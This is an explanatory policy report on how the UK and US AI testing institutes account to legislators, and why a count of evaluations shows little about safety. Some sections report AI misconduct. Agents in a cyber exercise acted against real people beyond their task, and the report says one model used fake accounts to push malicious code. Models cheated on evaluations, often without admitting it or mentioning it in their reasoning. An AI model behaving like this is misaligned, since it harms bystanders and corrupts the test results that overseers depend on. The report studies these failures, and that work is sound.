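# Counts of evaluations as a measure of accountability for AI testing institutes

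## What AI testing institutes do and whom they answer to

AI testing institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A model is the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT. A safeguard is anything the developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The United Kingdom founded its institute in November 2023, and the United States has one inside its Commerce Department. Both must account for the public money they spend, and their governments often do so by telling legislators how many evaluations the institutes have done.

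Suppose a minister tells a parliamentary committee that the British institute has tested more than 30 models. The members learn that the institute has staff who can run tests and that it got access to that many models. They still do not know which dangers the staff tested for, how hard they tried, whether they found anything, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. Nor can they tell whether the count includes every model that matters or misses the most dangerous one. How useful the figure is to the committee depends on what the institutes do and who is entitled to question them about it.

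### Two institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was originally called the AI Safety Institute. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. DSIT assigned it to run evaluations, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

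Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state at DSIT, renamed the institute in February 2025 and narrowed its remit. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, although the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among its first priorities for testing.

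In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Dividing the £66 million by the number of models tested would give a price per test that means little, because the institute also looks for remedies to the dangers it finds and briefs policymakers in the UK and allied governments.

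The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its record dates from before the change. It is much smaller than its British counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story published by ABC News, called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

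### From access to private report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. To run one, an institute first needs access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Other developers keep the weights private, and the institute has to ask them for access. To test such a model before release, which is called pre-deployment testing, the institute has to ask early and the developer has to agree.

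The kind of access matters as much as the date. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* that CAISI's agreements with those three companies allow testing in classified environments, and that CAISI studies versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Studying these versions lets testers find out how much chemistry a model knows when it would otherwise refuse every question about nerve agents.

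Next, the staff choose tasks to fit the risk. To test for cyber risk, they might give the model a practice network and see how far it can break in. For chemical and biological risk, they might compare its answers with those of specialists, or check whether a novice does better at a laboratory problem with the model's help. For loss of control, they look for abilities and habits that would let a system escape its operators' control, such as deceiving them, copying itself elsewhere or working around attempts to intervene. To test safeguards, they act as attackers and try to extract what the model is supposed to withhold, by hand or with automated tools.

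Some tests come from outside government. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that it had produced in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help agencies determine the risk that models pose in chemistry. Evaluations can also measure things other than danger. When CAISI examined the Chinese model DeepSeek, its conclusions covered accuracy and cost as well as security, according to Nextgov/FCW.

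Testers then have to interpret the scores. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may be harmless, or the testers may have failed to draw out what it can do. In the founding paper, DSIT treated the second possibility as a separate research problem and warned that evaluations might never establish the full limits of a model's capabilities.

Finally, the staff write up their findings, typically for the developer and officials first. The public may see a summary later, or nothing. There are good reasons to limit publication, since a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard would help anyone who wants to defeat it, and developers do not want rivals reading about unreleased products. DSIT also argued in 2023 that only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That is a strong argument for having a state evaluator,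 and the sensitivity of that knowledge also explains why outsiders see so little of the work.

### Testing by consent

Neither institute is a regulator. DSIT's founding paper ruled out certifying any system as "safe" and left release decisions to others. Three years later the position is the same. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will be told about an incident, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. The committee wants legislation to close these gaps. CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary.

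In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a model of the expert institution that a technological revolution requires (Narayan, 2026). The inspectorate started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison holds for expertise but not for enforcement. Parliament created the factory inspectors because the existing laws went unenforced, while AISI has no law on frontier AI to enforce.

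This affects what people can fairly hold an institute responsible for. If a developer withholds a model, or releases one despite a worrying report, the institute has not necessarily done anything wrong. Similarly, a rise in the number of models tested may owe as much to developers' goodwill as to the institute's efforts. An institute that depends on this goodwill may also hesitate to criticise a company in public, and a count of evaluations would not reveal that.

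### Who can ask the questions

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. DSIT invited this standard when it justified the institute by citing the need for "publicly accountable evaluations". Even if ministers send Parliament regular statements, they are not accountable in this sense unless someone receiving them can tell good work from bad.

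In the UK, the institute's directors answer to a department, the department to a minister, and the minister to Parliament. By convention, civil servants who appear before committees speak on the minister's behalf. The department was DSIT until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

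Narayan is the obvious minister to answer for the institute, since he holds the AI brief and attends Cabinet. But the same reorganisation split AI policy among several departments, and *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found it unclear how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. The institute's directors can also go directly to the prime minister, as they did at the end of November in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute's web page for the letter still listed DSIT as its parent department, four months after the announcement.

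Parliament's committees have also had trouble keeping up. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, and most examine a single department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined DSIT, and Kyle wrote to its chair in 2025, promising to keep both Houses informed about AISI's work. With DSIT gone, the committee was to become the Science and Technology Committee, with a formal remit covering only the Government Office for Science, as Research Agenda reported in *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the department of that name, but AISI belongs to neither that department nor the Government Office for Science.

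MPs scrutinise AISI and the government's AI policy through several committees. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan (2026) answered the business committee's chair from the Cabinet Office in September and agreed to meet him. AISI gave evidence alongside senior officials in October, at the session that the committee described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally scrutinised the Cabinet Office, and the chairs of the other committees question the prime minister in the Liaison Committee. Burnham (2026) wrote to the chairs on 30 November in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

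AISI already faces questions, but no committee with a science or technology brief has the formal job of questioning it year after year. This matters particularly for numbers, because someone has to remember what the institute reported last time and notice if it has started counting differently.

Scrutiny of spending is steadier. The National Audit Office, which is independent of government and reports to Parliament, audits every department's accounts and can investigate whether a department has got value for money. It has a legal right to see the documents it needs, but it may not question the merits of the policy. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee take up its reports and question the department's accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who is personally responsible for how the department spends its money. Both bodies cover all departments, so they could still scrutinise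 AISI's spending after it moved to the Cabinet Office.

None of these bodies can dismiss a director or change the institute's budget. A critical report embarrasses the minister, and by convention the government replies within two months. Ministers and the Treasury decide what else happens. The consequences are real but indirect, and they depend on whether the committee understood the work well enough to criticise the right thing.

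The institute may also have to explain its own mishaps. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in September that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents.

In the United States, CAISI's director formally reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, who reports to the President. Congressional committees set the budget and call officials to testify, and the Government Accountability Office audits on Congress's behalf. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story PBS News ran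 as *AP sources* (2026), that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. This is a problem for Congress because Commerce Department officials testify routinely, whereas presidents of both parties have resisted letting their White House aides do so.

### The results chain

The public funds an AI testing institute in the hope that it will reduce harm from AI. Money and staff allow the institute to run tests, the tests produce findings, the findings lead someone to fix a problem, and the fix reduces harm. Evaluators of public programmes call this sequence a results chain.

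Fire services in many towns send crews to people's homes to check their smoke alarms. The crews cannot insist on coming in or force anyone to replace a dead alarm, so they are a fair comparison for an AI testing institute that tests by consent. The figures for the fire service are invented.

| Link | Smoke-alarm visits | AI testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | A crew and a van | AISI's £66 million a year and 100-plus technical staff |
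| Tests | 2,000 homes checked | Models evaluated |
| Findings | 300 homes with a dead alarm | A safeguard that testers can get around |
| Fixes | Householders fit new alarms | The developer repairs the safeguard |
| Less harm | Fewer people die in house fires | Fewer people manage to misuse the model |

An output is what an organisation produces, here the 2,000 visits and the crew's reports on them. An outcome is what changes in the world because of the output, such as a working alarm on the ceiling or someone who wakes up in time. If the fire service publishes the number of visits so that councillors can form a view, with no level that it has to reach, the number is an indicator. If the council demands 2,500 visits a year and the chief officer's bonus depends on it, the number is a target. The crews may be doing the same work on the day the council makes that decision, but the chief officer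 now faces a penalty for falling short.

Measures further down the table are closer to what people care about, but the service has less control over them. The crew can decide to make more visits, but deaths in house fires also depend on how many people smoke in bed and what sofas are made of, so a good year may have little to do with the crew. No measure in the table is both fully within the organisation's control and plainly about safety, so even an institute that wants to be candid has difficulty choosing what to report to a legislature.

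The figure of 30 models belongs to the second link, but ministers sometimes report from further along the chain. In the September statement, Narayan told MPs that AISI's testing had found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Length here means roughly how long the task would take a skilled person. Unlike a count of models, this finding is evidence about the danger itself. To go one link further, an MP would have had to ask what anyone had fixed because of it.

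## The figures institutes report to legislators

AISI published its first total in November 2024, on its first anniversary. Oliver Ilott, then its director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models. They were writing on the institute's website for anyone interested, including people who might want a job there. They warned that AISI never endorses a model as safe and cannot publish all its results.

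By October 2025 the total had reached Parliament, after an MP asked DSIT to assess how compulsory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023 and had seen a clear upward trend in what AI systems could do. He did not assess compulsory testing or mention either of the 2024 warnings.

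AISI's next director, Adam Beaumont, used the same figure that December in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont 2025), under the heading "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before". The figure covers two years, although the heading seems to compare one year with another. Subtracting the 16 models tested in the first year leaves at least 15 for the second, so the published numbers are consistent with either a slight fall in testing or a large rise. Beaumont may well have been right that AISI tested more systems that year, but readers had no way to check.

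When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments for AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, again gave the total as over 30. Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), wrote "more than 30" in the annual report for 2025–26, which DSIT (2026) presented to the Commons on 14 July.

The wording had hardly changed in more than eight months. At its first-year pace, AISI would have tested about seven more models in the five months between Narayan's October answer and the end of March, when DSIT's reporting year closed. "More than 30" would still have been accurate whether AISI had tested those seven or none. A running total cannot fall, and rounding it down to the nearest ten hides most of the change between reports.

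The American total comes from a press release, not from testimony to Congress. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, issued on 5 May 2026, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. It gave no starting date for the count and did not list pre-release and post-release tests separately.

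NIST's figure of 40 counts evaluations, while AISI's figure of 30 counts models. One model can go through several evaluations, so the figures don't show that the smaller American centre has done more. The two totals may also overlap. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI had run several joint testing exercises with the US government, and each institute could fairly count those as its own. Ten institutes of this kind were by then working together in an international network, so anyone adding up national totals would need to know which institutes had tested which models together.

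Of all these figures, only the 16 covers a single year.

MPs can learn that AISI has tested more than 30 models, but the British government has declined to tell them whether particular models are among them. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. Later that month an MP asked whether AISI had assessed xAI's Grok before its launch. In February Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, again declined to say, citing commercial and security reasons.

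In autumn 2026, ministers told MPs more about the dangers of AI and less about the amount of testing. Narayan gave no total in his September statement. At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham read out two passages from AISI's letter to him, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In one, AISI's directors wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. Such a warning is more useful to MPs than another total, although they learn little from it about how well AISI does its job.

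In her House of Commons letter to Narayan that September, Chi Onwurah asked what confidence the government had that developers were evaluating their own models robustly enough before release. A total would not have helped answer this either, because the number of models AISI had tested did not show how robustly developers were testing their own.

### The department's annual reports

A department's annual report is its formal account to Parliament of the year's work and spending. In the 2025–26 report, Mian listed three other achievements alongside the total number of models tested: AISI had published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, agreed terms of access with the main developers and built up a technical staff of over 100. Mian also praised Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. All of these are things AISI has or has done, and Mian did not mention what the tests had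 found or what developers had done about it. Liz Kendall, then the secretary of state, did not mention AISI in her own statement.

Further on, DSIT reports its performance against four "priority outcomes". AISI comes under the third, "technology you can trust", where DSIT names the publication of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement. The trends report contains some important findings, including that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. DSIT tells Parliament which subjects the report covers but omits the findings.

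DSIT lists AISI's funding in another chapter, under "growth and prosperity", as £240 million within its research budget for the four years from April 2026. A reader who wants to compare what AISI costs with what it achieves has to look under two different outcomes.

DSIT has 12 key indicators for its four outcomes, but only one for "technology you can trust". That indicator is the percentage of UK adults who say they have encountered potentially harmful online content or behaviour in the past four weeks. In surveys by Ofcom, the communications regulator, the figure was 66% in the summer of 2025, 68% in each of the two previous years and 63% in 2022. DSIT warns that part of the rise since 2021 comes from adding new kinds of harm to the survey, which covers about 50.

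This number could stay the same whether AISI had a very good year or a very bad one. AISI mostly tests whether AI models help with things like nerve agents or breaking into computer networks, which few adults encounter when using their phones. There is some overlap because AISI's remit includes fraud, but nobody could trace a change of two percentage points in a national survey to its tests.

DSIT says it draws its indicators from official statistics or other public sources. This may explain the gap, since AISI's test records are neither. The rule works well for broadband coverage, but it leaves out any institute that keeps its results private. DSIT also says it is updating the indicators to fit its new outcomes more closely.

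The department's list of principal risks is no more useful to someone interested in AISI. At the end of March 2026 it had ten entries, and the two under "technology you can trust" were about disruption to public-facing services. None was about AISI losing access to models. The closest was "geopolitical conditions", which DSIT described as a threat to economic growth and rated unlikely. Six months later, AISI temporarily lost access to some new models at the request of a foreign government.

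DSIT also changed its outcomes partway through the year. From April to December 2025 it worked to three: economic growth, government productivity and "empowering citizens". It set these out in an Outcome Delivery Plan, which it agreed internally and did not publish. In December, after a change of secretary of state, it adopted the present four. It then reported on the whole year against these four, which it had held for less than four months.

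DSIT announced the subjects of the original outcomes in July 2025, but MPs cannot find out whether the plan contained any measure for AISI, let alone whether AISI met it.

MPs had even less information about AISI in 2025 than Mian's few lines gave them in 2026. In DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), the permanent secretary's statement mentioned AISI only to record its change of name, although AISI had published its total of 16 models that year. The department acknowledged that it had no published set of priority outcomes and metrics for 2024–25. One of its objectives was to ensure that new and existing technologies were "safely developed and deployed", but the examples of progress in its summary were broadband coverage and a plan for digital inclusion.

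In December 2025 the National Audit Office (NAO) published *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25*, an overview of the department that MPs could have used to prepare their questions. The NAO noted that work was under way to define priority outcomes and metrics for 2025–26. By then DSIT had been working to its unpublished plan for eight months and was replacing the outcomes in it. The NAO was summarising DSIT's July report, so its wording may have been out of date. It also placed AISI under a director general who was responsible for "AI opportunities" as well. One official thus oversaw both the promotion of AI and the testing of its dangers, and no published measure showed how well the testing was going.

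### Where the figures fall in the results chain

Most of the published figures cover the first two links of the results chain, an institute's resources and the tests it runs.

| Link | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | £240 million for AISI over four years; more than 100 technical staff; access agreements with major developers | DSIT |
| Tests | 16 models in AISI's first year | Ilott and Leung |
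| Tests | More than 30 models since November 2023 | Narayan, Beaumont, DSIT |
| Tests | More than 40 CAISI evaluations to date | NIST |
| Findings | AI performance doubling every eight months in some areas | AI Security Institute |
| Findings | Dozens of vulnerabilities in the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Beaumont |
| Fixes | "Tangible changes" to models before release, with no number | Narayan |
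| Less harm | 66% of adults met potentially harmful online content | DSIT |
| Less harm | More AI-assisted cyber-attacks reported in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined | Burnham, in Byrne's transcript |

The numbers become vaguer halfway down the table. Beaumont referred to "dozens" of vulnerabilities, but Narayan (2026), answering an MP in March in *Artificial Intelligence*, referred to "a large number". A month later Narayan said that AISI's findings lead to changes in models before release, but did not say how many changes or to which models. An MP could reasonably have asked how many of the vulnerabilities he had mentioned in March the developers had fixed.

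The figures in the last two rows don't measure anything AISI did. Burnham's figure came from reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence authority. A rise in reported attacks could mean that AISI's work on cyber risk is failing. But attacks might have risen faster without AISI, or organisations might have become better at noticing when an attacker has used AI. Burnham offered the figure as a sign that something was changing in the world, and it is adequate for that purpose.

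Even with a good measure of harm, MPs would not know how much harm is too much. The first of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in the UK's arrangements for AI safety is that the government has not defined acceptable harms or set thresholds for risk. A committee can therefore see that a number has risen, but not whether it has passed a level that ministers had promised to prevent.

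### The case for reporting counts

Counts are still worth having. They take almost no extra work to produce, because AISI has to know which models it has tested to do its work. An auditor with access to the test records could confirm a total of 31 models fairly quickly, whereas a claim that AISI has made the country safer could take years to check. MPs cannot see the list of tested models, so they would have to rely on the auditor.

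A count is particularly useful when an organisation is new. In 2023 it was far from obvious that private companies would give their most advanced models to a government body with no legal power to demand them. Ilott and Leung recalled that there was "no playbook" for what such an institute should be. A year later they could report 16 models and name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had cooperated. This showed that AISI could get started. The total of more than 30 is weaker evidence of the same kind, because by 2026 few people doubted that AISI was running tests.

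Regular counts can also reveal a collapse in activity. AISI's testing was interrupted twice in the late summer and autumn of 2026. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond the task they had been given. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that staff could now resume most evaluation activity.

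By then AISI had trouble getting models to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think highly of AISI's record, concluded that it can no longer count on early access.

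Someone following the running total would not have noticed the pause, since AISI had still tested more than 30 models. A monthly count of newly tested models would have given a committee a better chance of noticing it, especially if the count separated tests before release from tests after it, because AISI could otherwise have kept its numbers up by testing products already on sale. A quarterly count might not have shown a gap of 17 days. Even a monthly count might not have shown the pause in cyber testing if AISI kept testing the same models for other dangers.

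A drop in the count would not have shown the committee what had gone wrong either. AISI stopped the cyber tests itself, as a sensible precaution, while the loss of access began with a request from Washington. A committee that saw a drop might have unfairly blamed AISI for both, but it would at least have known to ask what had happened.

All of this applies to a count that an institute reports but doesn't have to raise. DSIT does set targets elsewhere in the same annual report. The government wanted gigabit broadband to reach 85% of premises by the end of 2025, and DSIT reports that it did. The government also wants 10% of civil servants to work in digital roles by 2030, and the share in March 2025 was 5.2%.

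The department's performance report has no target or key indicator for AISI's evaluations. Narayan did not mention a required number when he gave MPs the total, and neither did NIST when it announced CAISI's total. DSIT's unpublished plan may have contained a target. On the published evidence, though, AISI staff would not miss a target by spending six months on one dangerous model instead of running quick checks on ten harmless ones.

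## What a count of evaluations includes and what it can show about safety

AISI's total would rise by one whether its staff spent six months testing a dangerous model or a morning testing a harmless one. What the total shows about safety depends on what AISI counted, how thoroughly its staff tested, and which models they never saw. Even when a thorough test finds nothing, the model is more likely to be dangerous than most people would expect.

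### One month's work, four totals

Suppose an institute spends a month testing one model in four risk areas: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Its staff write 50 tasks for each area and let the model attempt each task 50 times, because a model that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the tenth.

| What the institute counts | Total for the month |
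|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Risk areas | 4 |
| Tasks | 200 |
| Runs (single attempts at a task) | 10,000 |

The institute could truthfully report any of these figures as its number of evaluations, and a minister who wanted to impress a committee would presumably choose 10,000.

Real projects vary just as much. AISI reported that the cyber exercise behind the incident it disclosed in August involved seven models, two cyber ranges (practice networks for a model to break into) and 122 runs. Research papers can involve far more runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) drew on tests of 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five or ten attempts by each model at every task, which works out at about 27,000 runs.

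Readers also can't tell from a total of more than 30 models whether AISI counts different versions of a model separately. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of what AISI called Anthropic's "upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which kept the same name after the upgrade. In 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved stages, of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

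An institute can report that it tested a model in two risk areas, but there is no sensible way to combine the scores. For software tasks that take a person an hour, AISI gives a success rate, which rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. For cyber tasks, it gives the level of human experience that a model can match, which rose from under a year to ten years or more.

Nobody can compare CAISI's total of evaluations with AISI's total of models without knowing what counts as one evaluation. CAISI's 40 evaluations could cover 10 models if it counts each risk area separately and usually tests four, or 40 models if it counts one evaluation per model. AISI's 30 models could likewise represent 30 evaluations or 120. Depending on the definition, either institute might have done several times as much as the other.

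The institutes' own usage doesn't settle what counts as one evaluation. In December 2024, AISI and CAISI, which was then the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), published what AISI called "a joint pre-deployment evaluation" of OpenAI's o1 model. The first part of CAISI's report on o1, US AISI (2024), has the heading "Cyber Capabilities Evaluations", so one evaluation contained several. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That assessment might have added one to AISI's total and several to CAISI's.

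An institute could make its count much clearer by publishing the numbers of models, versions, risk areas and runs side by side. A committee would then know how much testing had taken place, but not how good it was.

### How long the model gets to work

An AI agent attempts a task by writing out its reasoning, running commands, reading the results and trying again. Testers measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they have to stop the agent at some point. If they stop it too early, they may record a failure on a task it would have solved in another hour.

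For a long time, the token limit on each attempt hardly mattered, because models tended to get stuck and extra tokens only added cost. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the institute and the security company Irregular found that this had changed with the models released since November 2025. AISI let models spend up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at its private cyber tasks. The newest models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

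AISI illustrated the danger of testing with too few tokens by describing a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. A government could easily treat those two results differently, though both would come from a completed evaluation of the same model.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, checked whether the pattern held outside cyber security. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and received feedback on whether each answer was right in only half the attempts. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use.

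| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

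A budget ten times larger made a substantial difference in mathematics, while one 600 times larger made almost none in medicine, which rules out any simple rule of thumb about how much a bigger budget helps. The mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary for general readers, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The table shows gains of about one point or less on the same benchmarks because McFadyen and colleagues started from the highest budgets in common use. Both results are correct, but a legislator who saw only the first would think the budget matters much more than one who saw only the second.

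On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are only lower bounds. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. An institute that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have correctly reported that every model failed.

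A low score can still be good evidence of a model's limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, stopped improving on The Last Ones well before its budget ran out, which suggests that it had reached the limit of its ability. If an institute reports both the score and whether it was still rising, readers can distinguish a weak model from a test that ended too soon. AISI has started testing at several budgets for this reason, but its running total of models doesn't reflect this change.

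The token budget also affects the most informative figure that ministers have given MPs, which is how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. AISI used a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, close to the five months that Narayan reported in September. When it recalculated the trend with 50 million tokens for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which would turn a doubling time of five months into about three. With the larger budget, the length of task that the most advanced models could complete four times out of five rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

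A criminal gang could afford to spend this much. In the March study, the average attempt at AISI's 50 million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the size of the cyber set that McFadyen and colleagues used, would cost about $3,550 per model. An institute with £66 million a year could also afford that, though it would need skilled people to write the tasks and check the results. Low budgets are still worth testing because they show what someone with little money could do.

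These findings may not carry over to biological or chemical risk. In the cyber tests, the model found out when it had succeeded, as a real intruder usually would. Someone trying to make a pathogen may wait weeks to learn whether a step has worked. AISI expects extra computing to help less where feedback is slow or unreliable.

Testers can also fail to notice that a test has gone wrong. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts of agents at work. In some, the model had refused to do the task, and in others its tools had not worked properly. A simple score would record both as failures, although neither shows that the model lacked the ability. Someone has to read the transcripts, many of which are dozens of pages long, to find these cases.

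### When the model cheats

A test can also mislead when a model passes it by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The institute found attempts to cheat in all of its cyber evaluations and by every model it checked, even though none of the models was prompted to cheat.

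The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) puts the number of runs at 475 per model, which would mean that GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 of them. The true figure may be higher, because AISI used another AI system to search the transcripts for cheating and warned that it probably missed some. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

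If nobody notices that a model cheated, the testers credit it with an ability it has not shown. If they notice and throw out the run, they still don't know whether the model could have solved the task without cheating. Either way, the institute has completed a test but learned less than it appears to have. AISI noted that cheating had significantly affected an evaluation that METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

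Asking models whether they cheated does not solve the problem, because they did not reliably admit it. Fewer than half of their answers described the behaviour as wrong. Reading the reasoning a model writes as it works helps only sometimes, because models often cheated without mentioning it there.

AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. As far as AISI knows, it has never published a score that a model got by cheating, though it would have no record of cheating that nobody noticed. Reading transcripts still gives much stronger assurance than a count of evaluations can, but it takes time. Five models at 475 runs each produce 2,375 transcripts. AISI fears that pressure to keep up with faster releases could leave evaluators without enough time for these checks.

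The problem is not peculiar to Britain. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, discussed it on CAISI's research blog.

Evaluators can also learn from a model's cheating. In one of AISI's evaluations, staff accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried so persistently to get round it that it triggered a security alert. The test was worthless as a measure of skill, but it showed how the model might behave when it cannot do what someone has asked, which a safety institute ought to know.

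### The models nobody tested

Coverage is the share of important models that an institute has tested. Events in September 2026 showed how little the total number of evaluations indicates about coverage.

At the start of the month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cyber security and the life sciences, to a limited set of US organisations. AISI had not tested it. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before bypassed AISI when releasing a model. In the same week AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, which OpenAI rated as having "critical" cyber capability.

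So AISI could add a model to its total in the same week that it missed one it had strong reason to want. Agents of Mythos 5, an earlier model in the family, had acted against real people during AISI's cyber exercise. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

On 22 September the two companies launched three more models, which Kelly listed as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from AISI until after a US review. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure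 American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and OpenAI declined to comment.

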